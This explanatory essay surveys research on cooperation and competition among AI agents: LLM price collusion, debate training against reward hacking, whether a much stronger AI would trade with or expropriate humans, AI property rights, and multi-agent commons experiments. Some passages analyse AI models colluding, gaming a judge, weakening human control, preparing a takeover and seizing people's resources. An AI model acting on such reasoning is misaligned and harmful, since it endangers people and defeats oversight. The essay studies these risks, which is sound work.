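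Mixing the models did not reliably make Lee's markets more competitive. Gemini tended to open with the highest price and pull the others' prices up. Much like a contributor to a public good, it did the most for the sellers as a group but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which followed its lead but charged a few cents less and took some of its customers.

Whether sellers compete on price depends on the set-up as well as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs ended up charging close to cost, though some needed millions of rounds. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each round kept prices high. When the models instead saw a summary of their own profits, and chose only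 how likely each price would be over the next 25 rounds, competition pushed prices down.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

These results count against the system claim in one way, because cooperation among the sellers makes the market serve its customers worse. But they also weaken the argument that rivalry sustains itself, because in these experiments the rivalry breaks down and the market continues with high prices.

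### Rivalry as a method in AI

AI developers can avoid this problem by choosing zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses, so the players can't both improve their scores by colluding. Developers use such games for *self-play*, where a system trains against copies of itself. The opponent improves along with the learner, and the result of each game shows which side did better, so no human has to judge. Self-play produced TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, and later AlphaGo and OpenAI Five.

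*SPIRAL* (2025) applied the idea to language models, in the hope that playing games would make them better at other kinds of reasoning. Training against a fixed opponent failed, but self-play kept producing improvements. The method needs a large supply of games, so *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write new ones. Training on these games raised a small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 64.9.

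Rivalry contributed to that gain, but imitating a larger model contributed much more. The small model reached 62.5 by imitating a larger model that was playing against itself, and its own self-play added the last 2.4 points. Imitating the same large model on ordinary reasoning problems would have brought it to 60.8.

*Adversarial training* pits systems against each other. One system might search for inputs that make another fail, so that developers can train the second on its failures. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network to produce artificial images while another learned to tell them from real ones. Both networks improved, and the method became very popular for making realistic pictures. It was also notoriously unstable, because the first network often ended up producing only a few images that reliably fooled the second.

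Debate is the form of rivalry that AI safety researchers discuss most. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone will recognise it when a rival has a reason to point it out.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model played both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who tried to show that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each case eight times, and each player's reward was the share of judgments it won. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed high as training went on. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

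Debate can also help people make more accurate judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI advocate didn't improve it. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

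*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the findings vary. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, so it was not always a rival. Much of the benefit of debate may come from having an independent second opinion, which a cooperative colleague could also give.

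### The rules behind productive rivalry

All these contests depend on rules that the contestants can't change. *GameSmith*'s language models could invent games, but Li and colleagues kept the scoring code out of their reach. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as rules that constrain the debaters and tell the judge how to weigh their arguments. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had no word limit. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was too easily impressed by length. A penalty for exceeding a limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it sometimes stopped the critic from explaining itself properly.

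Markets need rules too, because the productive rivalry in the table is possible only if something prevents theft, sabotage and fraud. In the market with two rivals, each earns 16, but a seller that destroyed its rival's factory could earn 36 alone, so it would pay up to 20 for the sabotage. Total benefit would fall from 64 to 54, not counting the cost of the factory. If the courts catch half of all saboteurs, the penalty has to be more than 40 to deter a seller that cares only about profit.

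Trivedi and colleagues make roughly this argument against the view that competition will produce cooperation by itself. They say markets need low transaction costs, clear property rights and limits on harm to outsiders, as well as repeated dealings with identifiable partners. Without these, selection can lead to arms races, exploitation or monopoly. They think AI agents will often escape such limits, because their owners can retrain them or run them through shells that hide who is responsible. They also discuss an experiment in which competition between groups led language models to cooperate, but they say its designers had built in repeated games, known partners and fixed rules. The pricing experiments support this argument, since sellers often stopped competing when no rule barred collusion.

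A written rule isn't enough to prevent collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of language models that chose how much of several goods to sell. With no rule against it, the models colluded severely in 50% of runs, mostly by dividing the market between them. Adding a ban on collusion to their instructions didn't reliably reduce it. When a separate system monitored the market and imposed published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

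Some rules hold without any outside enforcer. Suppose the animals in the hawk–dove game fight for a prize if they reached it first and retreat if they came second. They never fight one another, and each averages 2 points, the same as in a population of doves. A hawk that ignored the rule would average only 0.5, because it would have to fight whenever it came second. The rule works only if both sides agree on who came first, which software agents could establish with a shared log. Injuries must also be serious enough to deter hawks. If an injury took away only 3 points, a hawk would average 2.25 and do better by ignoring the rule.

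### Is obeying an enforced rule cooperation?

A seller that leaves its rival's factory alone because the penalty is too high does what a cooperative seller would do. Holding back would mean giving up 20 if there were no penalty, but with the penalty the seller gives up nothing, since sabotage would lose it money. Whether this counts as cooperation under the working definition therefore depends on whether "immediate gain" includes the penalty. A practical test is whether the seller would attack at once if inspections were suspended. If it would, the rule has restrained it but hasn't made it a cooperator in any sense that would reassure its rival.

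If obedience counts as cooperation, markets are not a counterexample to the system claim. But Kant's devils would then be cooperating, and the claim would mean little more than that orderly systems need order. If obedience doesn't count, a well-policed market is a counterexample, because it works even though its members would ruin one another if they could. Trivedi and colleagues can still call such a market cooperative in their broader sense of the word.

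The more serious reply is that enforcement may itself need cooperation. A seller that would gain 20 from sabotage can offer the inspector 15 to ignore it, and an inspector who cares only about immediate gain will accept. A second inspector could watch the first, but the last inspector in the chain needs a reason other than immediate gain to do the job.

The cluster's operator has a selfish reason to police the drug agent and the fund agent, because it collects fees from both and would lose a customer if one drove out the other. It can do so without cooperating with anybody, for as long as it is strong enough to disconnect either of them.

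## Does a much stronger agent need partners?

The operator has little to fear from the drug agent or the fund agent, but it wants their fees. An agent that neither feared its neighbours nor wanted anything from them would lack even that reason to keep the peace. Most arguments for the agent claim don't cover this case, because they rely on retaliation, reputation and the losses from fighting, which give an agent a reason to cooperate only if the others can help or hurt it.

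Hume described what happens when they can't. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they can never make people feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that justice would place no restraint on people, and the creatures would keep their possessions only by permission. (Whether people would owe them more than this is a separate, moral question.)

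Philosophers use the term *circumstances of justice* for the conditions under which rules of justice serve a purpose. For Hume these included moderate scarcity and limited generosity, since people who had plenty of everything, or who cared about strangers as much as themselves, would have no use for property. In 1971 John Rawls added that people must be similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest. Two AI agents might meet this condition even if an AI and a human do not.

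The repeated game on the cluster gives the same result. Permanent retaliation deters the drug agent because a feud would cut its output from two jobs a day to one. Suppose it acquires machines of its own and could still complete 1.9 jobs a day during a feud with the fund agent. Restraint then requires a discount factor of at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.9), or about 0.91, instead of 1/2. If it could complete two or more jobs a day during a feud, it would overdraw however patient it was, because it would complete more jobs on the first day and at least as many on each later day.

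### What comparative advantage secures

An agent with nothing to fear may still want help, even from someone who is worse at everything. Economists explain this by comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of its other work to do the task than its partner would. Suppose an AI and a human technician can each spend a day either screening drugs or repairing machines.

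| | Drugs screened in a day | Repairs in a day | Drugs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| **Technician** | 2 | 4 | ½ |

The AI is far better at both tasks, but making four repairs means screening 40 fewer drugs for the AI and only two fewer for the technician. If the technician makes the repairs and the AI screens ten drugs of the technician's choice in return, the AI can screen 30 more drugs for itself than if it had made the repairs, and the technician gets eight more screened than by working alone. Both would benefit if the AI screened any number between two and 40 in return.

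Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Every hour of computing it spends steering repair robots is an hour it can't spend looking for primes, so it might hire people to look after its servers and give them vaccine formulas in return. As the AI gets better at finding primes, it gives up more of them for each hour it spends on anything else.

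But comparative advantage only shows that, if each side keeps what it owns, both do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. Suppose the AI could seize the technician's land and electricity and use them to screen another 60 drugs a day. It would then gain more than the 30 it gains by trading, unless the seizure used up too many of its own resources. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* states the general condition that stealing is better for the thief when the value of the property, minus the resources used to steal it, is greater than the value of whatever its owner would produce with it.

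If trade brings the stronger agent *g* a day, the seized resources would bring it *r* a day, and seizing them has a single cost of *C*, trade is at least as good when

*C* ≥ (*r* − *g*)/(1 − δ).

In the example *r* − *g* is 30, so the AI prefers trade only if it would lose at least 3,000 drugs by taking at δ = 0.99, or 30,000 at δ = 0.999. Patience makes cooperation between equals easier to sustain, but here it hurts the weaker party, because an agent that cares about the distant future has more time to make up its losses from an attack.

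The pay may not be enough to live on, either. The AI would never pay more than 40 drugs' worth for the repairs, and if the technician's food and heating use electricity worth 60, the AI does better without the technician. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, whereas one short of computer chips could trade with people, who don't need AI chips to survive. They add that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but it would have no obvious reason to leave people their electricity in the meantime.

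Another problem is that an AI can expand its capacity. A comment on *AI alignment through comparative advantage* points out that a person who wants to compute primes can do only so much work, so it makes sense to let others grow the food, but an AI's capacity isn't fixed. In the example, repairs reduce the AI's output by 40 drugs only because they take up 4% of its machine time. If it could add 4% more machines for the equivalent of one drug a day, it would pay the technician at most one drug a day, which is less than the technician could earn by working alone. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies of an AI still need chips and power, so something always remains scarce. That seems right, but scarcity protects people only if they can do without whatever is scarce.

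### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a far superior AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) objects that ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, or looking for leaks behind walls. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar. Grace estimates, from how fast meat ants strip a carcass, that such a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

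In her view, people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and an ant may not be able to remember an agreement for five minutes. Even a very simple message, such as an offer of a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the kitchen, would benefit both sides. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

Grace concedes that the comparison with ants is less favourable to people in another respect. Ants can do many things that people can't, but eventually there may be nothing that people can do and AIs can't. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while after AIs become very powerful. That is plausible, but it doesn't give people much security.

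Critics also reply that communication doesn't guarantee good terms. People communicate with dogs well enough to use them as guards and herders, and feed them in return, but people also decide which dogs may breed. Similarly, in the bargaining model, a far stronger agent can keep the peace on terms that are terrible for the weaker one. If it has a 99% chance of winning all 100 machines and would lose only one by fighting, it will insist on at least 98. The two sides could avoid a wasteful war, as the optimists predict, but the weaker one would keep at most two machines.

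### Agents without rivals

Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for an agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition and can therefore decide global policy alone. A world government could be one, and so could an AI. Nobody can retaliate against a singleton, and it has no use for a good reputation. It might still treat others well because it cares about them, but that would depend on its goals, so this possibility can't support an argument meant to hold whatever an agent values. The unconditional agent claim is therefore false for a singleton that can do everything it wants by itself.

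It is unclear how likely a single AI is to get that far ahead. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, discusses a model in which AI systems improve their own software. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Improvement speeds up by itself if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if *r* is below 1. The essay gives about even odds that *r* has recently been above 1, but only a 5–10% chance of a software explosion, because the supply of chips would hardly grow during one and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. This is a personal estimate from very noisy figures.

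In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) proposed two conjectures about when powerful agents disempower others. The *totalitarian convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents will do so "in all or almost all cases" if they are mathematically certain of an objective on which more is always better and the work is never finished. The possible exception is an objective carefully tuned to preserve every other agent, though Eckersley was unsure whether such tuning is possible. The *pluralistic non-convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. An uncertain objective might leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or give only a probability that one outcome is better than the other.

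Eckersley reasoned that other agents are likely to get in the way of any very specific goal, and that an agent unsure of what is best will more readily tolerate people who disagree. He saw the same pattern in human politics, where totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty. The paper proves theorems about how uncertain an objective must be, given certain ethical paradoxes, but it does not prove the claim about specific goals or the one about tolerance.

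The first conjecture is much more plausible if "powerful" means that the agent can disempower others with little loss to itself. It needs this condition because an AI that wants only to screen as many drugs as possible has exactly the kind of objective that Eckersley describes, yet at δ = 0.99 it would leave the technician alone if an attack meant giving up more than 3,000 drugs. The second conjecture is doubtful because an AI that can't decide between screening drugs and designing vaccines could use the technician's electricity for either. People who can switch an AI off also threaten nearly any objective it might have, so the exception could cover most of the cases that matter. Uncertainty is more reassuring if the AI regards people's objections as evidence about what it should be doing. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that agents with settled goals have a reason to weaken human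 control, whereas agents unsure of their goals may prefer to defer to it.

### Contracts instead of an attack

Several writers think the law could give even a misaligned AI, one with goals people don't want it to have, a reason to live peacefully with humans. Salib and Goldstein begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma. If people and an AI leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They argue that current law strengthens the AI's reason to attack, because a company may delete or reprogram an AI whenever it likes, so a misaligned AI has nothing to lose by rebelling.

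They propose to give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be useless, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce a contract to exchange a vaccine for computing time. In the model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

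Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only mean that more trades were needed. But discounting can defeat the argument. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − δ), which is only 3,000 when δ is 0.999. For the total to exceed 5,000, δ has to be above 0.9994. Larger gains from trade would lower this threshold, so the argument depends heavily on how much people have to sell.

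Even with enough patience, the new game is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, and mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI does better to trade when it sees more than a one-in-six chance that people will trade too. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance must be above about 91%. Granting rights might help by showing that people intend to trade.

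*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) recommends giving AIs legal freedoms instead of relying on control, because AIs that could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or escape from their developers' computers. Critics answer that whatever the law allows, some agents will gain by secretly breaking it. For example, an AI that is allowed to buy machines can buy some and steal others. Owning property helps because it gives the AI something to lose if it is caught, but someone still has to be able to catch it.

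*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs an inalienable right to own their weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and the computers they need to exist. One objection, which the paper itself raises, is that an AI might use this legal protection to prepare quietly for a takeover. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter mainly for AIs of middling power, since weak ones pose little threat and the strongest have no use for a deal. They think a middling AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. But the delay could be dangerous if the AI used it to become unbeatable, so they would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, or to keep all their affairs private. The claim that rights at worst delay conflict also depends on their model of the conflict, in which fighting is almost certain without rights.

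### Law among the strong

A proposal based on trade fails once people have nothing to sell. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) suggests they might be safe even then. Hanson compares people among vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values or want their labour, as long as the locals respect their property. He thinks robots might respect people's property if they kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure.

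*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why the strong might keep enforcing such a law. Everyone in a large group commits to siding with anyone others try to dominate. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority first, and risks punishment if the plan is discovered before then. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, which gives many in the winning majority reason to fear being robbed next.

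This reason not to rob people doesn't depend on what the AIs want, and it can outweigh a guaranteed profit. Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and would gain another 5 as its share of what people own. It does better to refuse if robbing people would raise its own chance of losing everything by more than about five percentage points. *The case for AI property rights* compares this with Alaska, whose private and state wealth comes to about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take all of it. The paper argues that they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. On this view, people could be safe even if they did no useful work.

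The argument doesn't apply to an AI stronger than everyone else combined, because that AI doesn't need to recruit anybody. The argument is also weaker if the AIs settle on a rule that only AIs can own property. If they all expected the robbery to stop with people, the loss of trust that is supposed to deter them would be small.

### How sure an agent has to be

An agent might wrongly believe that it is strong enough to do without partners. Suppose an AI expects to get 90% of what it wants by peaceful means, all of it by seizing power, and nothing if it tries to seize power and fails. It should try only if it is more than 90% sure of succeeding. If it also sees a 20% chance that people will shut it down even if it stays peaceful, peace is worth only 0.8 × 90% = 72%, and a 73% chance of success is enough. This is a good reason to offer AIs some security, but only if people can make the offer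 believable.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to ignore the risks of war. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave the world's resources intact, and work too fast for people to respond, even by destroying what the AI wanted. They suggest that people could make an attack more harmful to the AI's interests with a system that would automatically cripple advanced chip production. Such a system might deter a confident AI, but a false alarm could also trigger it.

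Uncertainty doesn't always favour the weak. Hume thought the great superiority of Europeans over American Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine that the Indians were as powerless against them as his helpless creatures are against people, and to throw off all restraint. An AI that overrates its strength may attack and lose, but the war would still be a disaster for its victims. An agent could also treat the weak well in case somebody stronger is watching, much as Soares's agents might cooperate with a rock if they expected others to judge them by it. But it would need some reason to think the watcher would reward kindness to people.

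### Cooperation that leaves people out

An AI that needs partners may not need human ones. Suppose two AIs hold 45 machines each and people hold ten. Neither AI can take the ten machines if the other defends them, but together they can easily take them and get five more each. Each AI does better by cooperating with the other, as the agent claim predicts, but they are colluding against people, who lose all ten of their machines. So evidence that advanced AIs need one another, or work well together, isn't evidence that they will keep working with people.

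Highly capable AIs might avoid war by reading each other's code and making binding commitments, but the same ability could weaken the protection that law gives people. Hanson's kind of law protects people partly because each AI fears being the next victim. Two AIs that could bind each other to rob people but not one another would have no such fear, and they would act like a singleton toward everyone else.

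*The case for AI property rights* expresses doubt that AIs will coordinate that well, partly because neural networks are so hard to interpret. If several AIs built another one to enforce a treaty, any of them could hide a back door in it. These doubts are reasonable, but the AIs would only have to trust one another enough to make the expected gain from robbing people larger than the risk.

The same author thinks that expropriation is most likely when a powerful and sharply separate society suddenly meets a weaker one, as when Europeans colonised Tasmania in the nineteenth century and slaughtered most of its people. Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach also differ enormously in power, but they are subject to the same law and Amazon leaves his property alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* applies this to design, arguing that a wide range of different machines, some of them partly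 human, would make it harder for a majority to agree on whom to rob. Separate laws for people and AIs would make it easier, because every AI would know in advance where the others expected legal protection to end.

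## What experiments with AI agents have found

Most of the arguments so far concern which actions would best serve an agent's goals. Experiments with language models can show what agents actually do, and whether those that defect earn more. To test the agent claim, researchers have to compare the earnings of cooperating and defecting agents. To test the system claim, they have to track whether something the agents share keeps working.

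### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The CoopEval experiments come closest to a direct test of the agent claim. In them, Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the cluster. In another, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. A player earns more by undercutting the other by a dollar than by matching the price, so step-by-step reasoning leads both to name $2. The other two games were about trust between an investor and a partner, and contributions to a public good.

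The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning). All have successors by now.

When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. On a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and averaged −0.13, which is worse than if everyone had defected. So in single-round games, the agent claim is false in practice as well as in theory.

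The researchers then added one of four mechanisms to each game, including repetition and reputation. Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had treated others. A fuller version also showed how those others had behaved.

A *mediator* is a program that makes decisions for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read beforehand. Suppose a mediator on the cluster holds back for both agents if both delegate, and overdraws for an agent that delegates alone. If the fund agent delegates, the drug agent gets two jobs by delegating too, one by overdrawing and none by holding back. If the fund agent doesn't delegate, the drug agent gets as many jobs by delegating as by overdrawing. The drug agent therefore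 never does worse by delegating.

A *contract* sets payments between the players that depend on what each of them does. Suppose an agent that overdraws has to pay the other agent two jobs' worth. If the fund agent holds back, the drug agent now gets 2 by holding back and 3 − 2 = 1 by overdrawing. If the fund agent overdraws, the drug agent gets 0 + 2 = 2 by holding back. If both overdraw, their payments cancel and the drug agent gets 1. Holding back is now dominant, without any payment from outside.

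The models had to design these mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all the players voted, and each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

| Mechanism | Average payoff in an equal mix of the six models | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
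| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation of 1,000 steps in which models that earn more than average become more common. The more cooperative models disappear when there is no mechanism, but with repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that use the mechanism badly disappear and nearly all those left cooperate. This is the best experimental evidence for the agent claim under stated conditions, because each model pursued its own payoff and the cooperative ones earned more when these mechanisms were in place.

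Tewolde and colleagues also prove that in any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, mediators and contracts can give the players the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can do the same if further rounds are likely enough. As in the folk theorem, the proof relies on the threat of a return to the worse outcome if anyone deviates.

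But the theorem doesn't rule out the worse outcome, in which everyone defects in every round and turns down every contract. That is still an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms. In the mediator example, an agent that expects its partner to overdraw gains nothing by delegating. The results of selection may therefore depend on the starting mix of strategies, as they did for tit-for-tat among defectors. The six models presumably included enough reciprocators at the start, but a population of committed defectors might not have changed.

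The poor results for reputation need another explanation, since the theorem covers reputation too. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, which defeats the purpose of keeping records. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended. They seem to have been unable to use the information well, and giving them more of it made the results slightly worse.

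Contracts had a different drawback. They move payoffs between players, so the gains could be very uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here.

Playing a game repeatedly doesn't always lead agents to cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their total reward.

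### Large anonymous groups

All four mechanisms let an agent respond to what particular partners do. An agent that shares a service with hundreds of strangers may be unable to do this. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. The researchers asked for half the strategies to serve the group and half to be selfish. Players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

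In the first of the three games, each player keeps a unit or contributes it to a pool, which doubles and is then split equally. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four, but only 2/64, or about 3%, in a group of 64. In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the third, players harvest from a shared stock that regrows after each harvest, but if everyone takes the larger of two possible harvests even once, nothing is left to regrow.

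The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. The table shows the population's final welfare, where 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Contributions towards a threshold | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users made up 81% to 91% of the population. They spread because they earned more than their neighbours. As users copied successful neighbours, they moved away from cooperation, and nearly all of them ended up poorer. This result counts against the agent claim for large anonymous groups and supports the system claim for a stock that can run out.

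Small groups did better, probably because some happened to contain only cooperative users, who earned enough that others copied them. Selfish instructions weren't always ruinous. In the groups of four that shared a stock, about 44% of the users were selfish, yet these groups still reached 91%. Most of those users had Gemini, whose selfish strategies were restrained enough in small groups to sustain the stock.

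These strategies were fixed once written, and the agents couldn't talk or build reputations. Large groups might do better with those options. But Willis and colleagues point to a similar case outside the laboratory, where crawlers collecting training data for language models have knocked some small code-hosting websites offline by competing to download from them.

Cooperation broke down even more clearly when Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents built on the same model tend to choose the same tactic, so a bad idea that might have occurred to one person in a crowd occurred to all of them at once. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on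 a protocol might prevent this, depending on the agents' goals and inclinations.

### When agents write the rules

Ostrom's fishers avoided ruin by making rules for themselves, and language models can do this too. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put five agents in charge of a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round. Any fish left in the lake doubled, up to the lake's capacity. After each harvest, the agents could propose laws written as short programs, preview each law's effects, and vote. Laws that passed took effect automatically.

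A lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 fish a round, and the five agents needed only 35. With laws, 75% of the communities lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5% without laws. Each condition had only 40 runs, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

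In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank to 56, which supplies 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. Laws made almost no difference. One community in 40 avoided starvation, compared with none when the agents couldn't make laws. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest of the group, but they almost never passed such a law if the preview named the member it would remove.

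Rehm tested this by putting the same law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Giving the community a reserve of 100 fish at the start raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5%, and in nearly all of those cases all five members remained. Letting the agents reason for longer raised the rate by the same amount, but in every successful case the group had removed someone.

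Agents can, at least sometimes, govern a commons that can support them. When it can't, restraint by everyone isn't enough, and the agents have to choose between cooperating with all their neighbours and sustaining the system. The eight models in this experiment, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, are all well behind the best now available.

### Cooperation whatever the stakes

Agents may also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with what they gain from it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

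If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only when *p* is above one half. At a risk of 10%, players who reach the target this way each keep 20 instead of an expected 36. Contributing in that case isn't cooperation in the working sense, because it leaves everyone worse off on average.

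Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 units on average and Grok 4.20 gave 37.4. A strong desire to avoid losing everything could explain contributions at low risk, but not at zero risk.

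Huynh and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in neutral language and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude's contribution fell to 0.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20 to 1.4, and Grok's hardly changed. Most of these models could therefore infer that contributing was pointless, but they contributed a fair share when the prompt stated no goal.

This habit makes a group look more cooperative than it may be with other partners. Groups made up entirely of Gemini agents always reached the target, usually with nothing to spare. When one of the six places went to Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute two units a round and then nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

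In the same game, a player can do better than its partners but worse than if it had cooperated. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90%, and one player skips its last payment of two units while the other five pay their full share. The pool stops at 118, short of the target. The defector has 22 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, so it expects 2.2, while the others expect 2 each. If it had paid, it would have had 20. Within a group, a player who contributes less than another always does at least as well, because the pool and the catastrophe are the same for everyone.

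It therefore matters whom agents compare themselves with. When Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation in a population of only six agents, who all played in one group, the lowest contributor came to dominate. At 90% risk, groups chosen by this process reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a randomly chosen model. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini's strategy of contributing exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk. One plausible reason is that agents in failed groups could now see that agents in successful groups were richer. This is consistent with the finding about groups of 64, because only the population grew here, and each group still had six agents. But the winner changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the models, so we can't conclude much from Gemini's win.

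### Unwilling or unable?

Agents may fail to cooperate because they lack the inclination or because they lack the ability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to distinguish the two by removing any disadvantage to helping. Ten copies of a model had tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

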